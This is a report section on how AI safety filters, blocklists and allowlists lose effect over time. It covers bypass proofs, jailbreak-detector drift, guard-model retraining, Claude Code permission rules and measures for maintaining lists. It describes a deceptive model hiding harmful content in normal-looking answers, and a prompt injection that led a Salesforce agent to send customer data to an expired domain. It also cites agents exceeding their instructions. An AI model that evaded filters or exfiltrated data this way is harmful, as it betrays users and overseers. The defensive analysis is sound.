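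The result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such puzzles are slow to solve. More importantly, it applies to a model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that attacks on computer systems have often begun as theoretical curiosities. Their proof shows that there are models a fast prompt filter can't protect, but not that any model now in use is one of them.

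The model in this proof also gives its harmful answer openly, so an output filter could catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore have a separate proof for output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. There, a malicious model hides harmful content in normal-looking answers, and the harm becomes apparent only when the answer takes effect in the world. This is a reason to worry about deliberately deceptive models, but it is less relevant to a user who wants readable instructions from a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

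Neither paper's proofs cover filters that examine the protected model's internal activations. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes a filter that uses these activations to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers also reads them. Such a filter can use the decoding the model has already done, which makes it a promising way to catch encoded messages that other filters miss. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee it would always work.

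Operators rarely need such a guarantee, because a filter that only makes attacks harder can still prevent many of them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that trained filters can do this, and recommend combining them with access controls and user monitoring. Xin and colleagues found that the attacks best at evading filters tended to be less successful at getting harmful answers. Disguising a request can also make the answers worse, as in the tests on Claude Opus 4 described earlier.

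The proofs show that a bypass can exist, but they do not estimate how long it would take to find or how useful the resulting answer would be.

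## How quickly blocklists and trained filters lose their effect

A filter that passes all its tests at launch can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Attackers write new jailbreaks, scam sites move to new addresses, and harmless products appear with names that are on the blocklist. How often an operator has to update a filter depends on how quickly it loses its effect, which varies widely. A popular list of advertising addresses lost about a tenth of its effect in two and a half months, while many phishing sites appear and disappear within an afternoon.

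### Three kinds of ageing

A shop's blocklist might contain only "Sunbird", the name of a rival's kettle. If the rival launches a second kettle, the list is missing an entry, and questions about the new kettle get through. If the rival discontinues the Sunbird and everyone forgets it, the entry becomes a dead rule, which no longer matches anything in real use. If the shop itself starts selling Sunbird garden chairs, the entry blocks questions from people who want to buy them.

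A missing entry raises the bypass rate, and an entry that has come to match harmless text raises the false positive rate. A dead rule, which no longer matches anything, changes neither rate, but reviewers still have to read it, and it can start matching again if the word returns with another meaning. Reviewers can use the log of blocked messages to find bad matches and rules with no recent matches, but not missing entries, because the log doesn't include messages the filter let through.

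Trained classifiers and guard models can also miss new attacks or start blocking new kinds of harmless text, even though they have no list entries to go out of date. Researchers call the change in traffic or attacks that causes these errors "drift".

No published study seems to follow a language model's word list over months or years, although developers use such lists. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents video-generating models, describes a guardrail that reduces each word of a prompt to its dictionary form and rejects the prompt if any of those forms is on a hard-coded blocklist, which stays the same until a developer edits it. The closest measurements of how lists become outdated come from web advertising and phishing, where researchers have compared lists with the live web day by day.

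### Advertising lists

EasyList is a public list of rules that ad-blocking browser extensions use to recognise adverts. Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, checked it against 5,000 popular websites every day for about four months in 2017. For each website where a rule had matched at least once, they recorded whether that rule still matched as it got older. The share still matching fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or roughly 10% in 75 days. With exception rules included (rules that cancel overly broad blocks), the loss was about 15%.

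The decline seemed to stop after about 80 days, but the evidence for this is weak. EasyList added a large batch of rules on day 45 of the 120-day study, so Drazner and colleagues could follow that batch for only 75 days. The later data come from a smaller group of other rules, which may have been more durable. If the decline had continued at the same pace, the rules would have lost nearly half their effect in a year.

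A rule can stop matching without letting an advert through, because the website may have removed the advert or been redesigned. Drazner and colleagues also followed Nano Defender, a much less popular list aimed at scripts that detect ad blockers, and found no decline. They take this as a sign that websites respond to EasyList, which most people use, and ignore Nano Defender, though they acknowledge that ordinary redesigns might affect EasyList's rules more.

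Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, checked directly for evasion by looking for blocked files that later appeared at new addresses. They found 1,612 cases in which an advertiser had switched to another web domain, but no general decline in blocking after EasyList added a rule. Some advertisers clearly evade the list, but much of the 10% loss may have had other causes.

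In the same study, Snyder and colleagues recorded the files that 10,000 websites loaded on 74 days between July and October 2018 and worked out which EasyList rules would have applied. They left out rules that only hide parts of a page. Of the rest, 90.16% never matched anything.

Age was probably not the main reason those rules matched nothing. EasyList gained 2,202 rules during the study, and only 9.45% of them matched anything, compared with 9.84% of the older rules. The new rules had less time to match anything, but if age were the main cause, they should still have done much better than the old ones. Many rules were presumably written for pages outside the sample, since the software opened at most a few pages per site and always from the same part of the United States. Deleting every rule with no match in 74 days would therefore remove some that still work.

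Some of the oldest rules were the most useful. One from September 2010, which blocks files stored in a folder called "ads", matched 748,330 times. Among rules that matched at all, those already on the list matched about six times a day on average, while new ones matched less than once a day. The first entries on a list tend to cover the most common items, leaving less common ones for later entries.

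EasyList's maintainers often kept rules for years. Over nine years they added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, and half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

Missing entries are harder to count. Hashmi, Ikram and Kaafar (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Online Ad-Blocking Blacklists*, used web archives to reconstruct 15 lists. On average, 19% of the advertising and tracking domains that a list caught in 2011 were ones it had never caught before. By 2017, that share had fallen to 10%. There may have been fewer new domains to catch, or the lists may have become worse at catching them. The study can't show which, because it covered only domains that were on at least one list.

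None of these percentages should be applied to a language model's word list, because words don't change the way web addresses do. But a word list also accumulates entries unless somebody removes them, and a broad entry for a common term is likely to outlast a narrow one written after a single incident.

### Phishing lists

A phishing site imitates a bank, delivery company or other organisation to steal passwords and card details. Browsers warn users about sites on a blocklist, so how well the warnings work depends on the listing delay, the time between a site's first use and its appearance on the list.

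In 2009, *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* reported tests of eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the toolbars caught fewer than 20% of the sites at first. Twelve hours later, each blocklist included between 47% and 83% of them. But 63% of the phishing campaigns lasted less than two hours, so these additions came too late for many victims. Two toolbars that also used general rules for recognizing phishing sites caught significantly more at the start. The toolbars flagged none of the 15,345 legitimate addresses tested.

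Oest, Safaei and colleagues split the delay into the time taken to find a site and the time taken to confirm that it is harmful. For *PhishTime* (2020), they set up 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites over nine months and reported them to the companies that run the main browser blocklists. The lists took as little as 55 minutes on average to block plain sites, but up to 2 hours and 58 minutes for sites that used common evasion techniques. Some sites with more sophisticated evasion never got onto a list. Because the researchers reported every site themselves, these times leave out most of the time needed to find one.

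Over five months, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, revisited 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry database every 30 minutes until each site disappeared. Half of the sites were gone within 5.5 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed only 18.4% of them. For those, the average delay before listing was 108.7 hours and the median was 5.8 hours.

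The study's best-known figure is that 84% of sites had gone down before Google detected them. The paper explains this figure in two different ways: that 84% of Google's detections came after the site had gone down, and that 84% of sites had gone down before the average detection time of 108.7 hours. The second is probably right, because a separate breakdown in the paper shows that about 16% of the sites Google listed stayed up for longer than that average.

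On that reading, the 84% makes Google look slower than it usually was, because a few very late detections raised the average to 4.5 days while the typical delay was close to the typical site's lifetime. The low coverage is the more serious weakness. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google didn't have access to the database they used. Together with the PhishTime results, this suggests that a blocklist can often block a site within one to three hours of a report, and that finding the site is harder.

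These results apply directly to a chat assistant that checks links against a list of known scam sites, since the sites are the same. They apply to word lists only by analogy, but an operator who learns about bypasses from complaints depends on reports in the same way.

### Why the speeds differ

A blocklist loses its effect quickly when the people it blocks can easily change addresses and gain a lot by doing so. An advertiser who moves to a new address has to get the websites that carry its adverts to load them from there, and may gain little because most users don't block adverts. According to Snyder and colleagues, 9% of Firefox users had Adblock Plus, the most popular extension, in September 2018. A phisher can put up a new site with a ready-made kit, and has much more to gain. Oest and colleagues estimate that Google's list protected about 80% of desktop users in 2019, so a listed site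 lost most of its potential victims.

An extreme case is malicious software that automatically generates new web domains to communicate with its operators. Switching domains takes almost no effort, and detectors of such domains lose accuracy over time even though they learn general patterns instead of storing addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three of these detectors on domains from later years. The share of malicious domains they missed rose sharply as more time passed since training, and retraining once a year helped only briefly.

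How much a listing delay matters also depends on how long the item stays in use. If people use a harmful item at a steady rate over a lifetime L, and it gets onto the list after a delay D that is shorter than L, then:

share of uses blocked = 1 − D/L

If a scam address is active for six hours and gets listed after five, it is blocked for only a sixth of that time. A new slur that circulates for five years can be listed after a month and still be blocked for 98% of that time. The operator can therefore be slow to list slurs, but updating a list of scam addresses once a day achieves little.

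How long a language model's blocklist entry keeps working depends on who is being blocked. Someone trying to get a banned word past the list sees the refusal at once and can respell the word in seconds, so the entry may fail within the same conversation. Shoppers who mention a rival's kettle aren't trying to evade anything, so an entry for its name may work for as long as the kettle is on sale. Jailbreaks are somewhere in between. Rewording one is easy, but finding a new universal jailbreak for a well-protected model took UK AISI's expert more than seven hours. A filter that detects the technique should therefore last longer than one that detects a particular wording.

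### Entries that block the wrong thing

At the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024) lists six of them: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In March 2023, the chatbot had produced false stories about Hood, an Australian mayor. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat also ended if a user typed "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt.

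OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that the company wouldn't explain why. The most likely explanation is a hard-coded list, because the error depended on the exact name and affected only the consumer apps. It did not occur in OpenAI's programming interface, so anyone testing prompts there would have missed it.

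Blocking a name stops harmless messages from the first day, because other people share it and because people like Turley and Zittrain, both law professors, come up in ordinary questions. The block can also become harder to justify over time. If OpenAI added Hood's name because an older model invented stories about him, the entry may have stayed after newer models stopped doing so. Nobody outside the company knows when it added the names, so the case can't show how quickly such entries become outdated.

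A few mistaken entries can cause a large share of a blocklist's removals. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the developers of a language model used an outside list of 4.6 million web addresses, originally meant for universities, to keep pornography, scams and similar material out of its training data. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list removed 0.73% of them. The developers then checked by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 times and found fewer than 100 domains listed by mistake, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. These domains accounted for a significant share of everything the list removed. The trial doesn't show whether the entries had been wrong from the start. An operator with a long word list can find its most damaging mistakes by checking the entries that match most often.

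### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most direct evidence on how trained filters lose their effect over time comes from *JailbreaksOverTime*, which covers late February to late December 2023. The paper used about 3,900 dated jailbreak prompts: 900 from online forums, 54 from WildChat, and 3,000 simulated by drawing ten a day from 76 prompts on the Jailbreak Chat website. Half of the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. The other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Nearly every jailbreak was combined with a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests. Another 19,650 prompts from WildChat served as harmless traffic.

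The researchers trained a detector, based on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of this data and did not update it afterwards. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. This is slow compared with phishing, but the detector still ended up missing about 27 times as many jailbreaks.

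They then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. No person labelled anything after the first month. Over the whole period, self-training cut misses from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could still recognise most of each week's prompts, and training on them prepared it for the next week's.

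The method depends heavily on a good start. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed:

| Human-labelled data at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on own labels | Retrained weekly on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

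In the last row, self-training did more harm than good. A detector that starts with too little data makes more mistakes, and each new version then learns them. Retraining less often made this worse. With one week of starting data and a new version only every two months, the miss rate was 4.5% at a 0.3% false positive rate, no better than without retraining. With a full month of labelled data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly.

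Attempts to save money also weakened the method. After retraining on all the data, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. When the researchers retrained it on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it missed 2.2%, slightly more than without retraining. A cheaper version, which trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model, missed 3.6% without retraining and 4.4% after self-training. Correct labels reduced this to 0.1%, so the detector's own labels were the problem.

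### How far the jailbreak results go

The prompts are three years old, and people wrote them for models that have long been obsolete. Each prompt is a single message, and the researchers kept only universal jailbreaks, which here means prompts that work with any harmful request a user inserts. Attacks that span several messages or are built for one purpose might change faster or slower. The exact size of the decline is also uncertain, because the 4.2% average has a margin of 2 points either way and the 5.5% for the last month comes from a single run.

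More importantly, the attackers in the data were trying to fool ChatGPT and similar models, not this detector, and they changed their prompts when those models stopped responding. If they had seen the detector's refusals, they would have had a reason to change their prompts faster and in ways it handled badly. Self-training could then make the detector worse, because it labels any jailbreak it misses as harmless and the next version trains on that label. The heavy reuse of 76 prompts probably also made the task easier, since a detector that has seen a prompt once will usually recognise it with a different request inside.

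The researchers' own test supports this caution. They gave the self-trained detector prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, and it caught only 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other.

They therefore built a second system that classifies prompts by what they do instead of how they read. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with each of ten others, keeps the rest of the wording and sends the results to a small model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, it classifies the wording as a jailbreak. This system caught 40% and 59% of the unfamiliar attacks and performed consistently over the ten months. But on the main data it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, partly because it ignores attempts that fail to produce a harmful answer. It could be more useful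 for finding new attacks to add to the detector's training data.

Longer or newer studies of this kind are scarce. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still relies on JailbreaksOverTime as evidence that detectors get worse as attacks change. The paper proposes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks as a group stop resembling the known ones, so the operator knows when to retrain the detector.

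### When the false alarms drift

A filter can get worse when its ordinary users change, even if attackers do nothing new. An operator usually sets the threshold on a sample of harmless traffic, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, warns that the false positive rate may no longer hold when that traffic changes. For example, a shop that starts selling kitchen knives will get harmless questions about blades, and its sample did not include such questions.

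In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers trained a malware detector on three months of software samples, set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, and tested it on each later month. In two of those months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless programs. At the higher rate, a language-model filter that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 6,200 of them instead of 1,000.

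The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, never fell below 0.9986, so an operator who watched only that figure would not have noticed a problem. The share of malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% in a month. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the unfamiliar malware and at least 97% of the familiar kind. Monthly retraining kept the false positive rate below 0.2% in every month but one, when it reached 0.34%. These rates are for software files and won't be the same for chat messages, but any filter with a fixed threshold can drift in this way.

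### Keeping a guard model up to date

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of them. Updating its guard model by hand took between a few days and two weeks for each new threat, and the team could handle only three or four threats a month.

Ming and colleagues distinguish between new jailbreak techniques, which disguise a familiar kind of harm, and harmful subjects that the guardrail was never trained on. Messages about these new subjects often contain nothing that looks like an attack. In one case, a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. When a threat was unfamiliar, the guardrail tended either to block most of the harmless messages that resembled it or to let through most of the harmful ones. As a trained filter goes out of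 date, it can therefore block too much as well as miss harmful messages.

An automated system used at Sangfor has language models write harmful and harmless examples of each new threat, then retrains the guardrail, mainly on the examples it currently gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system has been Sangfor's main way of updating the guardrail since April 2026, and in two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over.

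That is much faster than jailbreaks changed in 2023, but the 16 to 24 hours apparently don't include finding the threat. Sangfor's staff first have to learn about a new jailbreak technique from customers, their own tests, research papers or security forums, and then collect at least 30 examples. As with phishing sites, an attack that nobody has reported can keep working no matter how quickly the company retrains the model.

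## How allowlists go wrong over time

An allowlist can block a new scam site before anyone reports it, but an approved site can later become unsafe if it changes owners or adds a feature. People also add broad entries to save time and never remove them. As an organisation's needs grow, the list blocks more legitimate requests, until someone switches it off.

The longest record of these problems comes from web browsers. It applies directly to lists of web addresses that an AI agent is allowed to use, but only by analogy to lists of commands.

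### Trusted websites that can run an attacker's code

Suppose a bug in a shop's website lets someone post a customer review that contains program code. Each visitor's browser would run the code as if the shop had written it, so the code could read the visitor's account details, an attack called cross-site scripting. Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser feature, limits the damage from such bugs. The shop sends each page with a list of the domains it trusts to supply scripts, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. By default, the browser also blocks code written directly into the page, such as the code in the review.

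Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found 26,011 different policies:

| Policies | Number | Gave no protection against cross-site scripting | Trusted at least one unsafe domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.7% | 75.8% |
| In force and restricting scripts | 22,425 | 94.7% | 79.2% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 51.1% | 41.7% |

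About 88% of the policies in the second row allowed code written directly into the page, which makes the list of domains nearly pointless. Most of the failures in the first two rows came from simple mistakes like this rather than from the choice of domains. The strict policies had neither this setting nor an entry that trusted the whole web, so they are a better test of allowlists, and two-fifths of them still trusted an unsafe domain.

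These domains had unsafe features even though nobody had hacked them. Some served scripts whose contents a visitor could partly choose, and others hosted a popular programming library that runs instructions it finds in a page. Of the 15 domains that sites trusted most often, 14 had a feature of this kind. The true failure rates are probably higher, because the automated search didn't look for every kind of unsafe feature.

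These features do no harm on the domain's own pages, so its owner has no reason to remove them. The owner also may not know which other sites trust the domain. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show how many domains were safe when sites first listed them. But an owner can add such a feature at any time, so an allowlist can become unsafe without anyone editing it.

Long lists are especially vulnerable because one unsafe entry is enough to compromise the list. If each entry has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a list of 12, the median length in the study, has a 46% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95^12). A list of 50 has a 92% chance.

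Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended trusting individual scripts instead of domains. The website marks each approved script with a random value that changes every time the page loads, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, found such values in 24.7% of 170,057 policies in June 2026. The setting that allows code in the page appeared in 46.8%, though modern browsers ignore it when a policy also uses the random values. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2016 figures, which counted each distinct policy once.

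### Lists that become too much work

Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018 (*Complex Security Policy?*, 2020). They found 449 sites that had tried restricting scripts in CSP's test mode, in which the browser reports what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. Only 130 of those sites (29%) went on to enforce such a restriction.

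Airbnb started testing its policy in November 2014 but didn't settle on an enforced list of specific sites until March 2018. For two and a half years in between, the policy trusted any site with an encrypted connection. Airbnb changed it 222 times in that period to keep up with changes to its own scripts, even though the policy gave almost no protection against malicious ones.

Another 63 sites enforced a restriction for at least a month and then dropped it. Roth and colleagues couldn't always find the reason, but 25 of them had listed more and more outside companies, so upkeep may have become too much work. GitHub avoided this by moving its scripts to a single domain of its own, which was the only entry on its list of trusted script sources from October 2015 until the study ended.

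### When a trusted domain expires

If an organisation doesn't renew its domain name, someone else can register it. Roth and colleagues examined 373 sites that listed trusted domains for scripts and found that 50 (13%) had at some point trusted a domain an attacker could have exploited. Sixteen of the domains had no registered owner while they were on a list, and nine of those had expired after a site added them. Others were misspellings, including one that stayed on the credit-reporting company Experian's list for seven months. The researchers had registration records only from 2016 onwards, so they probably missed some expired domains.

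The same thing happened in 2025 with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Martin (2025) reported in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* that the security company Noma found that Salesforce's CSP still trusted an expired domain. Anyone could have bought the domain for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma showed that an outsider could trick an agent into sending customer data there. The allowlist didn't stop the transfer because it checked the domain's name, not its owner.

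Noma reported the problem on 28 July, and Salesforce regained control of the domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that on 8 September Salesforce also began blocking agents from producing links to outside domains that the customer's administrator had not approved. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software now replaces an unapproved address with a placeholder before the answer appears, so the browser never contacts it. This protects only against harmful addresses in answers, so agents that can use other tools need separate safeguards.

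The new rule blocks outside domains by default, but each customer now has to maintain a list of exceptions. An entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, not just its agents, and can use a wildcard to cover every subdomain of a site. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* covers entering a name and an address, but not an owner or an end date. If a customer approves a supplier's domain and the supplier later lets it expire, the customer could have the same problem Salesforce had.

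### How users of coding agents fill their allowlists

Coding agents use allowlists of commands. Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command, and a user who is tired of being asked can add a rule that allows similar commands in future. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Many of the rules were very broad:

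| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Use the "find" command, which can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address using "curl" | 21.3% |
| Upload code changes | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

The "find" rule resembles the unsafe domains in the CSP study, because users who approve it to search for files may not know what else it allows. Claude Code also proposes many of the rules. After a user approves several downloads, it may offer to allow downloads from any address. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding a command.

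Developers normally keep these files private, so the people who published them may be less careful than average. But Anthropic has reported similar behaviour among Claude Code users in general. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used it from the command line had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half did.

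Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human review, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People probably give little thought to rules they add late in a long session.

These figures support Anthropic's case for leaving the decision to auto mode's classifier. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the list of rules to ignore will never be complete.

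A classifier needs less upkeep than a list, but it also makes mistakes. In the tests Anthropic described at auto mode's launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from 9% to 30%.

### Keeping entries current and narrow

Each entry should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The system can warn the owner two weeks before an entry expires and delete it if nobody renews it. Without an expiry date, an entry stays until someone remembers to question it. A record of changes also helps, because it shows reviewers when each entry was added. According to Report URI's *What ten years of CSP data says about reporting* (2026), the US government's login.gov publishes its policy as code, along with every change ever made to it.

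Entries should also be as narrow as the work allows. The coding agent OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 commands to determine how much of each command to keep when a user chooses "always allow". *Harness Engineering* (2026) explains that a user who approves "git commit", which saves a code change, permits only that operation, not everything the "git" program can do. Claude Code users can also forbid one dangerous form of a permitted command. Anthropic's documentation states that a rule forbidding a command always overrides a rule allowing it, even if the allowing rule is more specific.

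Software can test whether a permission is necessary by running the same task with and without it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, used this test on instruction files in code projects, which attackers can use to make an agent request excessive permissions. Their method detected all 314 malicious sets of instructions and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. An operator could use the same approach to narrow an existing allowlist, but the test tasks would need to include rare jobs, such as year-end reports, to avoid removing permissions those jobs need.

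An automatic check should compare each domain's current registration date with the date it was added to the allowlist. If the registration is newer, the domain has probably expired and someone has registered it again. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a simpler version that blocks any domain registered after a chosen date, including domains on a CSP allowlist.

Neither check detects an attacker who breaks into a trusted company's website or a sale that leaves the original registration date unchanged. Both also miss domains that never expired but still point to a hosting service their owner no longer uses, where someone else may be able to claim them. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) found 1,449 such "dangling" domains among the million most popular sites. So the operator also needs to check where each domain points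 and whether the business behind it has changed.

Finally, the operator should count the legitimate requests that the list refuses. A rising count is an early warning that people may soon add a very broad entry or turn the list off. The total number of refusals is a poor measure because it includes attacks and software errors. GOV.UK, the British government's website, ran its policy in test mode for years and received so many false reports that it nearly stopped collecting them. Reading a random sample of 100 refusals each month would give a rough estimate without that burden.

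### Allowlist or blocklist for an agent that reads the web

Suppose a company's research agent tries to open 10,000 web pages a month, and 50 of them are harmful, for example because they contain hidden instructions for the agent. Suppose also that the allowlist covers 90% of the legitimate pages, the blocklist catches 40% of the harmful ones, and staff spend three minutes dealing with each wrongly refused page.

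| Per month | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages opened | 2 | 30 |
| Legitimate pages refused | 995 | 5 |
| Staff time on refusals | 50 hours | 15 minutes |
| Staff time on upkeep | 7 hours | 1 hour |

The two harmful pages that get past the allowlist are on approved sites where anyone can post. The allowlist stops 28 more harmful pages than the blocklist but takes about 55 more hours of work, or about two hours for each extra page stopped. It is worth the extra work if the agent can read customer records and send email, since one hijacking could be very expensive, but not if the agent only summarises public news and has no access to anything private.

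The result also depends on how widely the agent needs to browse. If it reads only technical manuals from a few sites, the allowlist might block 50 legitimate pages a month and take 20 minutes to maintain. Stopping each extra harmful page would then take only about three minutes of work.

An operator can also let the agent open approved sites freely and use a blocklist and a classifier to check all other pages. Asking a person to approve each unlisted site would probably add little protection, because Claude Code's users rarely refuse a request.

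## Tracking and maintaining a list in use

A blocklist's length is a poor guide to how well it works, because a list with thousands of entries can still miss most of what its operator wants to stop. The operator needs to know what the list blocks, what it lets through and how quickly new items are added. Researchers developed most of the measures of these things on lists of network addresses and adverts. The same measures work for a language model's word list, but the published figures don't apply to it, because words spread and change differently from addresses.

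### Six measures and what they miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of known harmful items that are on the list | Items nobody has noticed, and how often people use each item |
| Listing delay | Time from an item's first use to its listing | Items that never get onto the list |
| Precision of hits | Share of blocks that were correct | Everything the list lets through |
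| Share of dead rules | Share of rules with no match in a set period | Rare rules that stop something serious |
| Overlap | Share of entries that are also on another list | Whether either list is right |
| Successful appeals | Share of blocks reversed after a complaint | Users who leave without complaining |

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defines coverage, delay and overlap for threat lists, which companies share or sell so that others can block known attackers. It compares 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of malicious files.

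Measuring a blocklist's coverage requires an independent record of what should be on it. To build one for addresses that scan the internet for weak points, Li and colleagues monitored a "telescope" of about 16 million mostly unused addresses, where nearly all incoming traffic is unsolicited. They recorded 20.7 million scanners in three months. Nine lists of scanners combined included only 1.7% of them, and about 10% of the scanners that contacted more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day.

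No complete record of harmful language exists to check a blocklist against. An operator can estimate the list's coverage by collecting terms from user reports and from messages that got past the list, then checking how many were already on it. The estimate will be too high, because the collection leaves out terms that nobody noticed.

A term that appears once a year also adds as much to coverage as one that appears every hour. In Hashmi and colleagues' study of advertising lists, one list with 1.25 million domains accounted for about 66,000 detections on popular websites, while EasyList, with about 14,000 domains, accounted for 394,000. The archived copies of the larger list stop in 2013, which may explain part of the difference, but many of its entries were evidently of little use.

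Delay in listing an item is hard to measure because the operator rarely knows when people first used it. Li and colleagues measured delay from an item's earliest appearance on any list. When they measured from the telescope's first detection instead, the median delay was longer for every scanner list they could compare, and was between one and three days for all but one. Comparing lists only with one another hides any delay they share. Items that never get listed have no delay to measure, so an operator who gives up on difficult cases will seem to be getting faster. A report on delay should therefore include the share of known items still missing from the list.

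Li and colleagues define a list's accuracy as the share of its *entries* that belong there. They couldn't check every entry, so they looked for obvious mistakes, such as the addresses of very popular websites. They found some on 21 of the 47 lists, including addresses used by GitHub and Dropbox. One such entry could cause more wrong blocks than hundreds of good entries cause correct ones. An operator should therefore measure precision over blocks, which weights each entry by how often it matches.

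For overlap, Li and colleagues use the share of list A that is missing from list B:

differential contribution of A = entries on A but not on B / all entries on A

If list A has 1,000 entries and list B has 400 of them, A's differential contribution relative to B is 60%. Someone who already has B can use this figure to decide whether A is worth buying. Most threat lists had little in common. Among scanner addresses, 73% were on only one list, and for malware and spam the share was over 97%.

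An entry that appears on only one list may be a discovery or a mistake. One paid malware list shared less than 1% of its entries with the others, but about 3,500 of its entries were addresses of content delivery networks that serve many harmless websites. Two lists can also share an entry without both adding it quickly. *A different cup of TI?*, a study of paid threat lists, found that the few entries two vendors had in common reached the second vendor's list about a month later on average. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used such lists cared less about coverage than about saving analysts' time. A small team maintaining a word list has limited time too, so it should also record the hours it spends on the list.

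The measured share of dead rules depends on how the software logs matches. If it stops checking a message after the first match, a rule that always comes after another matching rule will look dead, even though it would catch the same messages on its own. The share also depends on the period the log covers, since a rule about election fraud may match nothing for two years.

Successful appeals are useful because each one identifies a specific mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how many mistakes there are. The number of successful appeals can double just because the operator made the appeal button easier to find.

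### Stability and diversity

Hashmi and colleagues used two scores to describe how the items a list catches change from year to year. Stability compares this year with last year:

stability = items caught in both years / items caught in either year

Diversity is the share of this year's items that the list had never caught before:

diversity = 1 − (items caught this year and in any earlier year / items caught this year)

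Suppose a list caught 100 different scam addresses last year and 120 this year, with 80 in common. It caught 140 different addresses across the two years, so stability is 80 / 140, or 57%. Of the 40 addresses it caught this year but not last year, it had caught 10 in earlier years. The other 30 are new, so diversity is 30 / 120, or 25%. The seven advertising lists with the most detections had average stability between 50% and 60% and average diversity between 20% and 30%.

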